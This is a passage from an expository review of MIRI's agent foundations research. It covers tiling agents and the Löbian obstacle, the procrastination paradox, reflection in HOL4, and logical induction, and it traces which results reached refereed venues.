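Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 draft, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". According to its announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the draft was about 20,000 words long and aimed at mathematicians. An agent tiles if it will approve a successor much like itself, with similar goals, which can then approve another, as in a repeating pattern of tiles.

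This is a case of Vingean reflection, or trusting a successor without predicting everything it will do. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they could conclude that it was trying to win because they knew how it searched for moves.

### Why an agent can't approve its own copy

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) addressed the problem in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, published at the AGI conference. Their agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for each observation, such as doing nothing. A second component, the suggester, may be clever but isn't fully trustworthy. It proposes a different action, along with a proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and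 takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it follows the fallback policy.

Now suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design. The parent needs a proof that this is at least as good as its own default action. The natural argument goes like this:

1. The parent proves that the replacement will work, so that the successor chooses the next action. (The model also allows for a chance that something goes wrong.)
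2. It proves that a successor that only ever followed its own fallback policy would do at least as well as the parent's default action.
3. From the successor's code, it proves that the successor will always either follow its fallback policy or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
4. If everything the successor proves is true, the successor does at least as well as its fallback policy, and so at least as well as the parent's default action.

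The argument covers every possible observation at once, so the parent never has to work out what the successor will do. The difficulty is in step 4, where the parent must prove, in its own formal system, that whatever the successor's system proves is true. If both use the same system, then by Löb's theorem it can prove this only if it already proves all the statements to which the claim applies. For example, it would have to prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the fallback policy the worst one possible. By Gödel's theorem, the system would also be inconsistent.

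Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The agent's designers don't face this obstacle, because they can believe the system is sound without proving its soundness within the system. The agent acts only on proofs, so it can't use the argument that convinced its designers.

Fallenstein and Soares show that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that doing so is useful. A Gödel machine can't prove that a new version using the same proof system is sound. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. It can't rule out that its proof system is inconsistent and that, if left unchanged, it might accept a faulty proof and happen to take the best possible action.

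### The procrastination paradox

Adding an axiom that the agent should trust successors using the same system would not solve the problem. It would make the system inconsistent and would also justify a plainly bad decision. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed but doesn't care when, or by whom or what. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in the same situation at the next step.

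The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed. Since it trusts its future proofs, it concludes that waiting is fine. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, doesn't make this mistake. It can't prove that its later proofs will be true, so it can't justify waiting, and if its default action is to press the button, it presses it. The Löbian obstacle leads to the right action in this case. A good remedy for the obstacle has to let the agent approve safe successors without letting it put off pressing the button forever.

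Christiano and colleagues tried replacing proofs with probabilities in a 2013 draft on probabilistic logic, but Fallenstein later found that their system has almost the same paradox.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy, from the 2013 draft, uses a sequence of progressively weaker theories. Let T0 be ZFC, and let each later theory be the previous one plus axioms stating that whatever the previous theory proves is true. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the agent uses T0, and the argument can't justify another rewrite. Starting with T1000 would allow more rewrites, but each successor would still use a weaker system than its parent.

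Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one sound. The definitions look circular because each theory's axioms mention the next theory. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon wrote up a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that such definitions pick out a single sequence. He adds that the result "might already be in the literature".

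The theories in the draft's endless sequence are consistent, but they prove some false statements about the ordinary whole numbers. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that this is unavoidable. If every theory in an endless sequence includes Peano Arithmetic and proves the next one sound, the theories have only non-standard models. The button helps show why. Each agent proves that the button will eventually be pressed, but nobody presses it at any ordinary numbered step, so the proofs can only be true in a non-standard model, which has extra numbers beyond all the ordinary ones.

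In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein describes a repair she found with Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. All the theories in the sequence are sound, but each proves the next reliable only for statements that some finite check would refute if they were false. "The AI never destroys the world" can qualify, because a computer could check a simulated world one step at a time, but "the button will be pressed eventually" doesn't, because the agent might still press it later, however long someone has waited. An agent that uses these theories can approve successors indefinitely, as long as it can state its safety requirement in this form.

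Fallenstein and Soares adapt their agent to this restriction by summing utility over time, with less weight on later steps. The agent then has to compare two infinite sums. They rewrite the comparison as a claim about every pair of finite cutoffs: the new action's total up to one cutoff, plus the most it could add afterwards, is at least the default action's total up to the other. If the utilities, the weights and the total weight are all computable fractions, a computer can check each case.

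This kind of trust can't be extended much further. Trusting a theory about statements of the permitted form is equivalent to believing that it is consistent. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from a known result about 2-consistency, a stronger condition that also rules out some false theorems. The result is that no program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent.

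### What the AGI reviewers received

MIRI released the AGI paper as a working paper on 6 May 2014, and Fallenstein and Soares published it in the proceedings of the August conference in Quebec City. The paper contains the whole argument for approving a successor, the reason it fails when both agents use the same proof system, and the button example. A reviewer who knew Löb's theorem could check all of this from the paper.

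They had less information about the remedies. Fallenstein and Soares describe the falling sequence in one paragraph and state that its consistency is easy to show if a certain very large infinite set exists. For the endless sequence, they cite Fallenstein's unreviewed report and omit some details of how to apply it for lack of space. The theorem about non-standard models isn't in the paper.

The refereed conference paper therefore covered the main problem in the 2013 draft, but only some of the attempts to solve it. It counts as a full publication of the obstacle and the paradox, though its most promising remedy still depends on a proof that no outside referee is known to have checked.

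### Putting a logic inside itself

A year later, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a MIRI research associate at the University of Cambridge, turned to software. According to MIRI, Fallenstein worried that theory alone might mislead researchers about where the engineering difficulties lay. Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015) uses HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), where statements can be about functions and sets as well as individual objects.

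Kumar and others had already defined a copy of HOL inside HOL4. The ordinary "outer" HOL can reason about the formulas and proofs of this "inner" HOL as mathematical objects. They had also proved that anything provable in inner HOL is true in all its models. But this doesn't show that the corresponding outer statement is true, because a model may give the symbols different meanings. For example, the inner symbol for "the next number" has no meaning until a model assigns it a function.

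Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that makes the meanings match. Given a statement in outer HOL, it works as follows:

1. It translates the statement into a formula of inner HOL.
2. It goes through the definitions the statement depends on and builds a model in which the inner symbols have the same meanings as the outer ones.
3. It proves that the inner and outer meanings agree, starting with the smallest parts of the statement and working up to the whole.
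4. It combines this with the earlier result to prove that if the inner formula is provable, the outer statement is true.

The last line is the kind of self-trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out, so the software needs an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an uncountably infinite size that can't be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. They prove in HOL4 that a collection of this size provides the model of set theory that the earlier work had assumed. Set theorists often study such cardinals, but ZFC can't prove that they exist if it is consistent.

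According to MIRI, the most important unexpected difficulty came from polymorphism, which lets one HOL definition apply to many types of object. For instance, "list" can mean a list of numbers or a list of truth values, and the model must interpret each one correctly. The software handles only the finitely many cases that a given statement uses. It consists of about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script.

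### Updates that can approve more updates

The method above works only once, because inner HOL doesn't include the assumption about the cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar extend the method with model polymorphism, an idea from Section 6.3 of Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection*, an unreviewed MIRI report.

Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. The new version may have different rules for approving later updates. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) mean that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Before installing v, the system demands a proof in inner HOL of the following:

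For every t, if C(t), then Safe(t, v).

The software proves that if such a proof exists, then C(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v). Trusting the proof uses up one cardinal. But installing v also uses up one update, so for the starting system v0 to be safe for t + 1 updates, v only has to be safe for t. If v0 is also safe before any updates, then C(t) implies Safe(t, v0) for every t. Successors of v0 must meet this same condition, so a successor can keep v0's rule and still be accepted.

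With three cardinals, for example, the system is safe for three updates, and the first new version is safe for the remaining two. The falling sequence of theories also loses one level of trust at each step, but an agent that starts with T7 has a fixed limit built into its proof system. Every version of the operating system can use the same rule, with t left as a variable.

Guaranteeing safety for any number of updates still requires assuming C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar state that set theory with a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of infinity, provides a model in which this assumption holds. They describe such assumptions as not uncommon in set theory. An agent using this method depends on those assumptions being acceptable.

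HOL4 had checked the theorems and the code was public, so the ITP referees didn't have to verify every step by hand. They could concentrate on whether the definitions captured what Fallenstein and Kumar intended. HOL4 couldn't check that, or whether the operating system was a good model of a self-improving agent.

### How far the software goes

In 2016 the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy collected one external and two internal reviews of the paper. The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support an arbitrarily deep tower of such reasoning in a general-purpose logic. They estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to start a similar project immediately (Open Philanthropy, *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda*, 2016).

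Fallenstein and Kumar's paper shows how an agent could justify trusting its successor's proofs, but the same reviewer pointed out that they had not built a self-updating program. They had defined what a proof in inner HOL is, but apparently hadn't written a program within HOL that could check one. The operating system in their example would need such a checker before it could install anything.

The internal reviewers doubted that the obstacle would matter for practical AI. One cited Paul Christiano's essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* and thought an agent could judge its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use to judge theirs. The other expected future systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, and saw simpler solutions even for agents that rely on proofs, such as adding enough axioms of trust for any chosen number of successors. This is essentially the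 falling sequence, whose limit on rewrites is a serious drawback only if nobody can say in advance how many will be enough.

These doubts about the choice of problem don't challenge the theorems, but they weaken the case that the theorems help with AI safety. That case depends on future systems using proofs or running into a similar difficulty without them.

Kumar and Fallenstein received a grant from the Future of Life Institute to build simple agents that use model polymorphism in Botworld, MIRI's simulated grid of robots that run programs and can build other robots. Kumar described the outcome in an interview for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019). He said his team had built much of the groundwork, but that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been a massive undertaking. He also spoke of learning what it would take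 to build a prototype, and mentioned logical inductors as another possible approach.

### The reports that stayed in-house

MIRI's publication list gives no refereed version of any report in the table below. Some of their contents did reach a refereed paper.

| Report | What later appeared in a refereed paper |
|---|---|
| Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (2013 draft) | The Löbian obstacle and the falling sequence, at AGI 2014 |
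| The Procrastination Paradox (2013 note) | The button argument, at AGI 2014, without the theorem on non-standard models |
| An Infinitely Descending Sequence of Sound Theories (2013–6) | The main result, at AGI 2014, without its proof |
| Fallenstein's Monster (2013–7) | Nothing listed |
| Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined (2013–8) | Nothing listed |
| The 5-and-10 Problem and the Tiling Agents Formalism (2013–9) | Nothing listed |
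| Decreasing Mathematical Strength in One Formalization of Parametric Polymorphism (2013 note) | Nothing listed |
| Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic (2014 working paper) | A brief mention of the result, at AGI 2014 |
| Distributions Allowing Tiling of Staged Subjective EU Maximizers (2014–1) | Nothing listed |
| Tiling Agents in Causal Graphs (2014–5) | Essentially the same proof in a different setting, at AGI 2014 |
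| Vingean Reflection (2015–2) | Model polymorphism, at ITP 2015 |

Of the reports that stayed in-house, *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) contains the least that is missing from the refereed papers. It represents the world as a network in which each node's value depends on the nodes that feed into it. The parent and its successor are two of the nodes. Soares first assumes that the parent is certain it can install its successor, then allows for accidents such as a cosmic ray corrupting the program. With a few definitions, his proof becomes the one in the AGI paper. His account of how to represent Botworld as such a network has no refereed counterpart.

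*Understanding Trust*, a later paper by Abram Demski, argues that a desirable property is unlikely to tile by itself, because any proof that a successor will keep it relies on other facts about the agent, which must also carry over. Demski therefore recommends studying whether a whole agent design tiles.

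## Logical uncertainty at the AGI conference and TARK

An agent that acts only on proofs has no basis for decisions that depend on a statement neither proved nor refuted. Mathematicians are in that position most of the time, and they treat some conjectures as more likely than others. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, many mathematicians could reasonably have become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, though his result doesn't prove it. From 2013 MIRI's researchers looked for a rule for how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to unproved statements. Their main answer, logical induction, dates from 2016.

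### Why probability theory demands certainty

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Suppose the claim is true. Anyone with enough time could prove it by computing the digit, so it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, similar reasoning forces the probability down to 0. Both cases rule out the natural answer for someone who hasn't computed the digit, which is about 10%. The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem by 1950.

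Bayes' theorem describes how to learn from observations, so it doesn't help with logical uncertainty. For example, someone who knows how to compute π but is unsure of a digit needs more time to think.

Logicians call an assignment of probabilities to sentences coherent if it gives 1 to everything provable and 0 to everything disprovable, and if P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for every pair of sentences φ and ψ. No reasoner with limited time can be coherent about all of arithmetic, so the problem is to find a weaker standard that still rules out foolish beliefs.

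### Two early drafts

"Definability of 'Truth' in Probabilistic Logic", the 2013 draft by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, deals with self-reference. Alfred Tarski had shown that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". The draft replaces truth with a probability P that the system's sentences can refer to, and requires that whenever a < P(φ) < b, P assigns probability 1 to the statement "a < P(φ) < b".

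If a sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1/2", the only consistent value of P(G) is exactly 1/2, as with the program that asks a reflective oracle about itself and then does the opposite. P can't assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is exactly 1/2, only to statements that it lies in a range around 1/2. The draft proves that a coherent P with this property exists, using the same kind of fixed-point argument that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano later used for reflective oracles. Because P is coherent, it also assigns probability 1 to every theorem, so the draft makes no progress on the problem of limited time. MIRI posted the draft on its own site and lists no refereed version.

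Christiano addressed reasoning with limited time in "Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics", MIRI's technical report 2014–3. He proposed a tractable algorithm that relaxes the demand for logical consistency, so that the reasoner can make useful inferences without knowing every consequence of its beliefs. Ian Hacking had suggested something similar in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such schemes don't require probabilities to respect an implication until someone proves it, but don't determine which probabilities to use before then. This report, too, was published only by MIRI.

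### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) approached the question through a single example. Under Benford's law, which many natural collections of numbers follow, the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30.1% for the digit 1. The powers of 3 provably follow it too. The test uses a very sparse sequence of these powers, written 3↑ⁿ3. Its first members are 27 and 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next is a tower of 3s that many levels high, each the exponent of the one below, and nobody is likely ever to learn its first digit.

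For a large n, 30.1% is about the best quick estimate of the probability that the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1. An algorithm passes the Benford test if its answers approach 30.1% as n grows and it gives each answer within a fixed time limit that depends on the sentence being assessed. In much of the earlier work, an algorithm could revise its guess forever, and only the final value counted.

A programmer could pass by writing 0.301 into the code. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a general version that covers every set of sentences whose truth looks like repeated tosses of a biased coin. They call such a set an irreducible pattern with probability p. Every sentence in it must be provable or disprovable, and a program must be able to recognize members quickly. The main condition concerns attempts to beat the coin. Suppose a program of k bits quickly selects some of the sentences, and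 let r be the proportion of provable ones among the first m that it selects. Then for some constant c that works for all such programs,

|r − p| < c · k · √(log log m) / √m.

Real coin tosses stay within such a bound with probability 1. The permitted gap shrinks about ninefold when the number of selected sentences grows from 10,000 to a million. The theorem covers all irreducible patterns, but it implies the original Benford test only if the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 form such a pattern, which is conjectured but not proved.

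The algorithm finds a probability for sentence number N by trying the candidates 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each candidate P it considers pairs of short programs, X and Y, that both accept sentence N. X stands for a class of sentences to compare N with, and Y narrows the class. Among the sentences that both programs accept, the algorithm counts those it has time to decide, Q in all, and finds the fraction F that are true. The candidate's score for this pair is the larger of the length of X and

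|F − P| · √Q / (length of Y · √(log log Q)).

For each candidate, the algorithm finds the lowest score that any X gives for each Y, then takes the highest of these scores. It returns the candidate for which this highest score is smallest.

To see why this works, let Z be the program that recognizes an irreducible pattern with probability p.

1. If P is close to p, then choosing X = Z keeps the score below a fixed bound, because no Y can select a part of the pattern whose frequency strays far from p.
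2. If P is some distance from p, then choosing Y = Z confines every X to sentences in the pattern. For a short X, the fraction F approaches p while √Q keeps growing, so the score passes any bound. A long X has a high score because of its length.
3. For large N, the candidate with the best score must therefore be close to p.

The running time is of the order of T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N), where T(N) is the time allowed to the programs.

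Garrabrant and colleagues end with two open questions. They show that the algorithm's probability for any provable sentence approaches 1 as pairs of negations are added to the sentence, which gives the algorithm more time to run without changing what the sentence means. They don't know whether the probabilities converge for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. They also ask whether any algorithm can pass the general test while its probabilities approach a coherent assignment.

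According to MIRI, the paper came out as technical report 2015–11 on 12 October 2015, and the group edited it for the AGI conference in June 2016. The October text includes every proof. The main argument needs only two short lemmas, so it could fit in the conference's ten pages. A referee with some background in computability could have checked it in a day.

### Two preprints from April 2016

MIRI's researchers next worked separately on how probabilities should fit together and on how to learn them from experience. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, addresses the first problem. An algorithm whose beliefs become coherent only in the limit can hold absurd ones for an arbitrarily long time. For example, if a slow program will output a single number, the algorithm could give 100% to both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" until it finishes running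 the program, even though it could have determined much earlier that both can't be true. Inductive coherence is a stronger condition that also constrains these intermediate beliefs, and the preprint gives an algorithm that meets it.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies a forecaster that predicts the results of large computations after seeing the results of smaller ones. There is no limit on how late the result of a large computation may arrive. Forecasters are usually judged by their average shortfall against the best available expert, but the paper shows that with unlimited delays this shortfall may not approach zero, even for an optimal forecaster.

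Suppose, for example, that a million predictions all depend on one hidden coin toss, and the forecaster learns the result only after making them. An optimal forecaster says 50% every time. An expert who always says heads has an even chance of being right every time, and would then seem far better than the optimal forecaster. The next batch could be longer still, so luck never averages out.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by judging forecasters only on widely spaced predictions that are independent of each other. Their algorithm converges on the best possible predictions, but they call their bounds on how long this takes "very weak". Neither preprint has a refereed version on MIRI's list.

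### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction combines the two lines of work. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner who gives φ a probability of 75% must buy or sell such shares at 75 cents. Bruno de Finetti and Frank Ramsey had similarly defended ordinary probability theory by showing that someone with incoherent beliefs will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. Their standard is too strict for a limited reasoner, since a bookmaker can win by knowing one theorem that the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by limiting the bookmaker's computing power as well.

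The definition has four parts:

- A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, that gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1.
- A deductive process is a computable procedure that adds to a finite list of accepted sentences each day. The standard example lists, on day n, every theorem of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- A trader supplies a strategy each day, which is a rule that turns the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes to write down the strategy for day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n³.
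- A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit.

On any day, the accepted sentences rule out some combinations of true and false. The trader's plausible net worths are the values of its holdings under the combinations that remain. Checking which combinations remain uses only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", so a finite computation can do it.

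Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process accepts the sentence on day 10, the trader exploits the market, because it has risked at most $4.50 before then and gains 50 cents every day from then on.

A trader can also profit without owning a share that pays out. Suppose that "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. The trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the process accepts "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 under every combination of truth values that is still possible.

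A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor, and their main theorem is that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor.

Unlike the experts in most prediction algorithms, traders don't need to predict anything. If φ costs 30 cents and "not φ" costs 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 70 cents and be sure of $1 without knowing what φ means. Each trader corrects one kind of mistake in the overall set of beliefs.

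### Why the prices settle

The first consequence is that the price of each sentence approaches a limit. Suppose the price of φ didn't. Then, for some number p and margin ε > 0, the price would fall below p − ε infinitely often and rise above p + ε infinitely often. A trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, making at least 2ε per round with no upper limit on the total. No efficiently computable trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price must converge.

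The rules allow only strategies that change continuously with the price, but this one switches abruptly from not buying to buying at a threshold price. The trader must instead buy a fraction of a share that grows smoothly as the price falls. It also has to limit its risk. If it bought 10 shares before selling, then 100, then 1,000, its possible losses would have no limit even though every round made a profit. In the full proof, the trader never holds more than one share. Its cash then grows without limit, and the share it holds can't be worth less than nothing.

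Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of the other results in the same way. They suppose that the market lacks some good property, describe a trader that would profit from this, and conclude that the property must hold.

### How to build a logical inductor

The first of the construction's three components, Budgeter, takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and scales down the trader's trades so that it can't lose more than b dollars under any combination of truth values that is still possible. Budgeter doesn't change the trades of a trader that never comes close to this limit.

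TradingFirm combines all the efficiently computable traders into one. No program can determine in general which traders are efficient, so TradingFirm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial and stops each program when it reaches the polynomial's time limit. It gives the trader numbered k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b) and adds one more trader each day. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm can't lose more than that. If any trader exploits the market, the firm does too, because a fixed fraction of that trader's profits exceeds everything the others can lose.

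MarketMaker then sets the day's prices in response to the firm's strategy. Consider a rule that takes a list of prices and adds to each the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, keeping each price between 0 and 1. Because the strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit whatever turns out to be true. MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to limit the firm's profit on day n to at most 2^(−n) dollars. The firm's total profit is therefore less than $1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

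Continuity also lets the market price paradoxical sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would balance the market. If its orders have to change continuously with the price, it can't switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does neither.

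The existence proof takes up less than ten pages and uses no mathematics more advanced than Brouwer's theorem.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed logical inductors to be computable and impossible to exploit in practice, which are two of those properties, and show that ten more follow.

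In the limit, the prices form a coherent set of probabilities. The price of a theorem approaches 1, and the price of a contradiction approaches 0. If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a sentence, its price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

The more surprising results concern the probabilities a logical inductor assigns before the limit. Suppose that a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but that no single proof covers every input. The statement that it outputs one of these on input n is easy to write down, but proving it by running the program may take far longer than n days. A logical inductor learns the pattern and gives the nth statement a probability close to 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones. The result holds for any sequence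 of theorems that a program can write down efficiently.

The inductor learns frequencies when there is no pattern to find. For example, if no method available to the traders can predict distant digits of π, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10% as n grows. The Benford algorithm could also learn frequencies, but the inductor is coherent in the limit as well, which the earlier paper had left as an open question.

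A logical inductor also has sensible beliefs about programs that never stop, even though no general method can identify them. Given a sequence of such programs that is easy to write down, and any computable function f, the inductor learns to expect that the nth program won't stop within f(n) steps. If the underlying axioms are consistent, it likewise learns that no contradiction will turn up within any such limit. The axioms can't prove their own consistency, by Gödel's theorem, but the inductor can come to rely on it from experience.

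The results on self-trust are relevant to the Löbian obstacle, which is that a consistent proof system can't assert of every sentence that if it proves the sentence, then the sentence is true. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it gives φ at least 95% now under that supposition. This can't hold exactly in every case. If φ is the sentence "my probability tomorrow will be below 50%", then φ is false on the supposition that its probability tomorrow is 50% or more. The theorem therefore lets the inductor consider its future probability only to limited precision. A logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions, so the theorem doesn't establish when an agent should approve a successor.

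### No useful guarantee of speed

All these results describe what happens eventually. They don't give the day by which the inductor will have learned that a digit of π is a 7 about 10% of the time. This is partly unavoidable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any logical inductor over axioms that can describe programs, no computable function gives the time a provable sentence's probability will take to come within a given distance of 1.

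If such a function existed, a program could decide whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a day after the function's deadline on which the probability is still too low. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the probability settles somewhere below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability for such axioms, so the function can't exist.

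The construction is also very slow, because it tries price lists one after another. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a definite running time, since it depends on the order in which the construction lists traders and fractions. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compare it with Solomonoff's predictor. Nobody can run that predictor, but its basic idea of rewarding accurate experts and penalizing complicated ones is common in machine learning.

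Five of the 17 properties are missing or in doubt. The inductor doesn't run efficiently and can't focus on the questions that matter for a decision. It isn't clear whether it has reasonable beliefs about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, which the agenda's decision theory needs. It's also unclear whether it gives a new theory proper credit for explaining old evidence. The fifth property is Haim Gaifman's requirement that a reasoner who sees every instance of a general law confirmed should become certain of the law. No computable method that is coherent in the limit can satisfy it.

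### The preprint and the TARK paper

The group circulated a short draft on 6 August 2016, according to MIRI, and posted the full preprint on 12 September. They revised the preprint twice over the next three weeks and again on 13 December 2017. The short draft became technical report 2016–2, which they were still editing in November 2020. The 2017 conference paper is a separate text.

Garrabrant and colleagues had fifteen pages at TARK for work that takes up more than 125 in the preprint. The comparison below follows the preprint's order.

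| Preprint | TARK paper |
|---|---|
| Introduction, with 17 desired properties | Similar opening, with the 12 properties that logical inductors have |
| Related work | Shorter, with some added work on how the beliefs of limited agents change |
| Notation | Half a page |
| Exact definitions of traders, strategies and exploitation; the criterion; the existence theorem | The criterion and the theorem, with strategies and exploitation described in words |
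| Twelve groups of properties | Eleven theorems, on limits, outpacing deduction, self-knowledge and self-trust |
| Construction of a logical inductor | Omitted |
| Five selected proofs | Omitted, apart from informal sketches of two |
| Discussion, variations and open questions | Three paragraphs |
| Appendices with the remaining proofs | Omitted |

The TARK version omits some of the preprint's theorems, including those on calibration, pseudorandom frequencies and conditional probabilities. It keeps the digits of π as an example of what a good reasoner should do, but without the formal result. Its self-trust theorem is slightly weaker. In the preprint, the threshold for the future probability may depend on the market's own prices, while in the TARK version it must come from an efficient computation that doesn't use them.

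The TARK paper also adds a comparison of the self-trust theorem with the principle that Löb's theorem rules out. Another addition is an example of a reasoner that expects its future self to reject φ if φ is true and accept φ if it is false. Such a reasoner could still expect its probability for φ to stay the same on average, so a theorem that rules out predictable changes doesn't by itself establish trust.

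A note at the end of the introduction says that the paper omits proofs and describes some results only at a high level for lack of space, and refers readers to the preprint for the rest. The paper sketches two proofs, for the convergence of prices and for learning sequences of theorems, in a few sentences each. A reviewer could follow these sketches and see why the criterion is attractive, but could not have verified either result, because the paper never defines a trading strategy exactly. The paper gives no sketch for the existence theorem, without which the other theorems might describe something that no computer program can be.

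The preprint had been public for months, and a careful reviewer could have checked the existence proof in an afternoon or two. The proofs of the remaining properties take up over 40 pages of appendix. TARK accepted the definition as interesting and the claims as credible, but its acceptance is not evidence that anyone read those proofs.

No journal version seems to have followed. dblp lists none, and MIRI's revision history mentions only the preprint's four versions, though it names the journal or conference behind its edits to several other papers. Neither source shows whether the group submitted the full text to a journal, and neither records any peer review of the proofs.

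### Kosoy's estimators and forecasts

Vadim Kosoy and Alexander Appel worked on a related problem and did publish their proofs in a journal. "Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators", first posted in 2016, replaces logic with the theory of how hard problems are on average. Suppose questions come at random from a known distribution and no fast program can answer them all. A fast program can still give a numerical estimate of each answer. Kosoy and Appel call an estimator optimal if no other fast program has a noticeably smaller average squared error.

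For yes-or-no questions, such an estimate behaves like a probability. An optimal estimator assigns 10% to each possible value of a digit it can't compute, if no other fast program can do better. Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimators exist under various conditions and obey counterparts of several laws of ordinary probability. Their approach measures how good an estimate is on average over many questions of a given size, whereas logical induction tracks one reasoner's beliefs about every sentence over time.

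The *Journal of Applied Logics* published the whole argument in 2020. No other long treatment of logical uncertainty in this group was published in full.

Kosoy's "Forecasting Using Incomplete Models" (2017) applies the idea of a market of gamblers to ordinary sequences of observations. A Bayesian forecaster needs hypotheses that give a probability to everything it might see. Kosoy allows hypotheses that cover only part of it, such as "every second bit is 0". Kosoy proves that if one of a countable list of such hypotheses is true, the forecasts come to agree with it, even if the rest of the sequence is too complicated to predict. MIRI lists this paper only as a preprint.

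## Decision theory in The Journal of Philosophy, and a rejected paper

MIRI's decision theory requires an agent to ask what would happen if its own decision procedure, a fixed computation, gave a different output. Logical inductors may not handle this kind of question well. An AI conference published a short paper on the idea in 2015, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published a long one in 2020. A philosophy journal rejected a third paper, which contains the fullest argument for the theory.

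### Newcomb's problem

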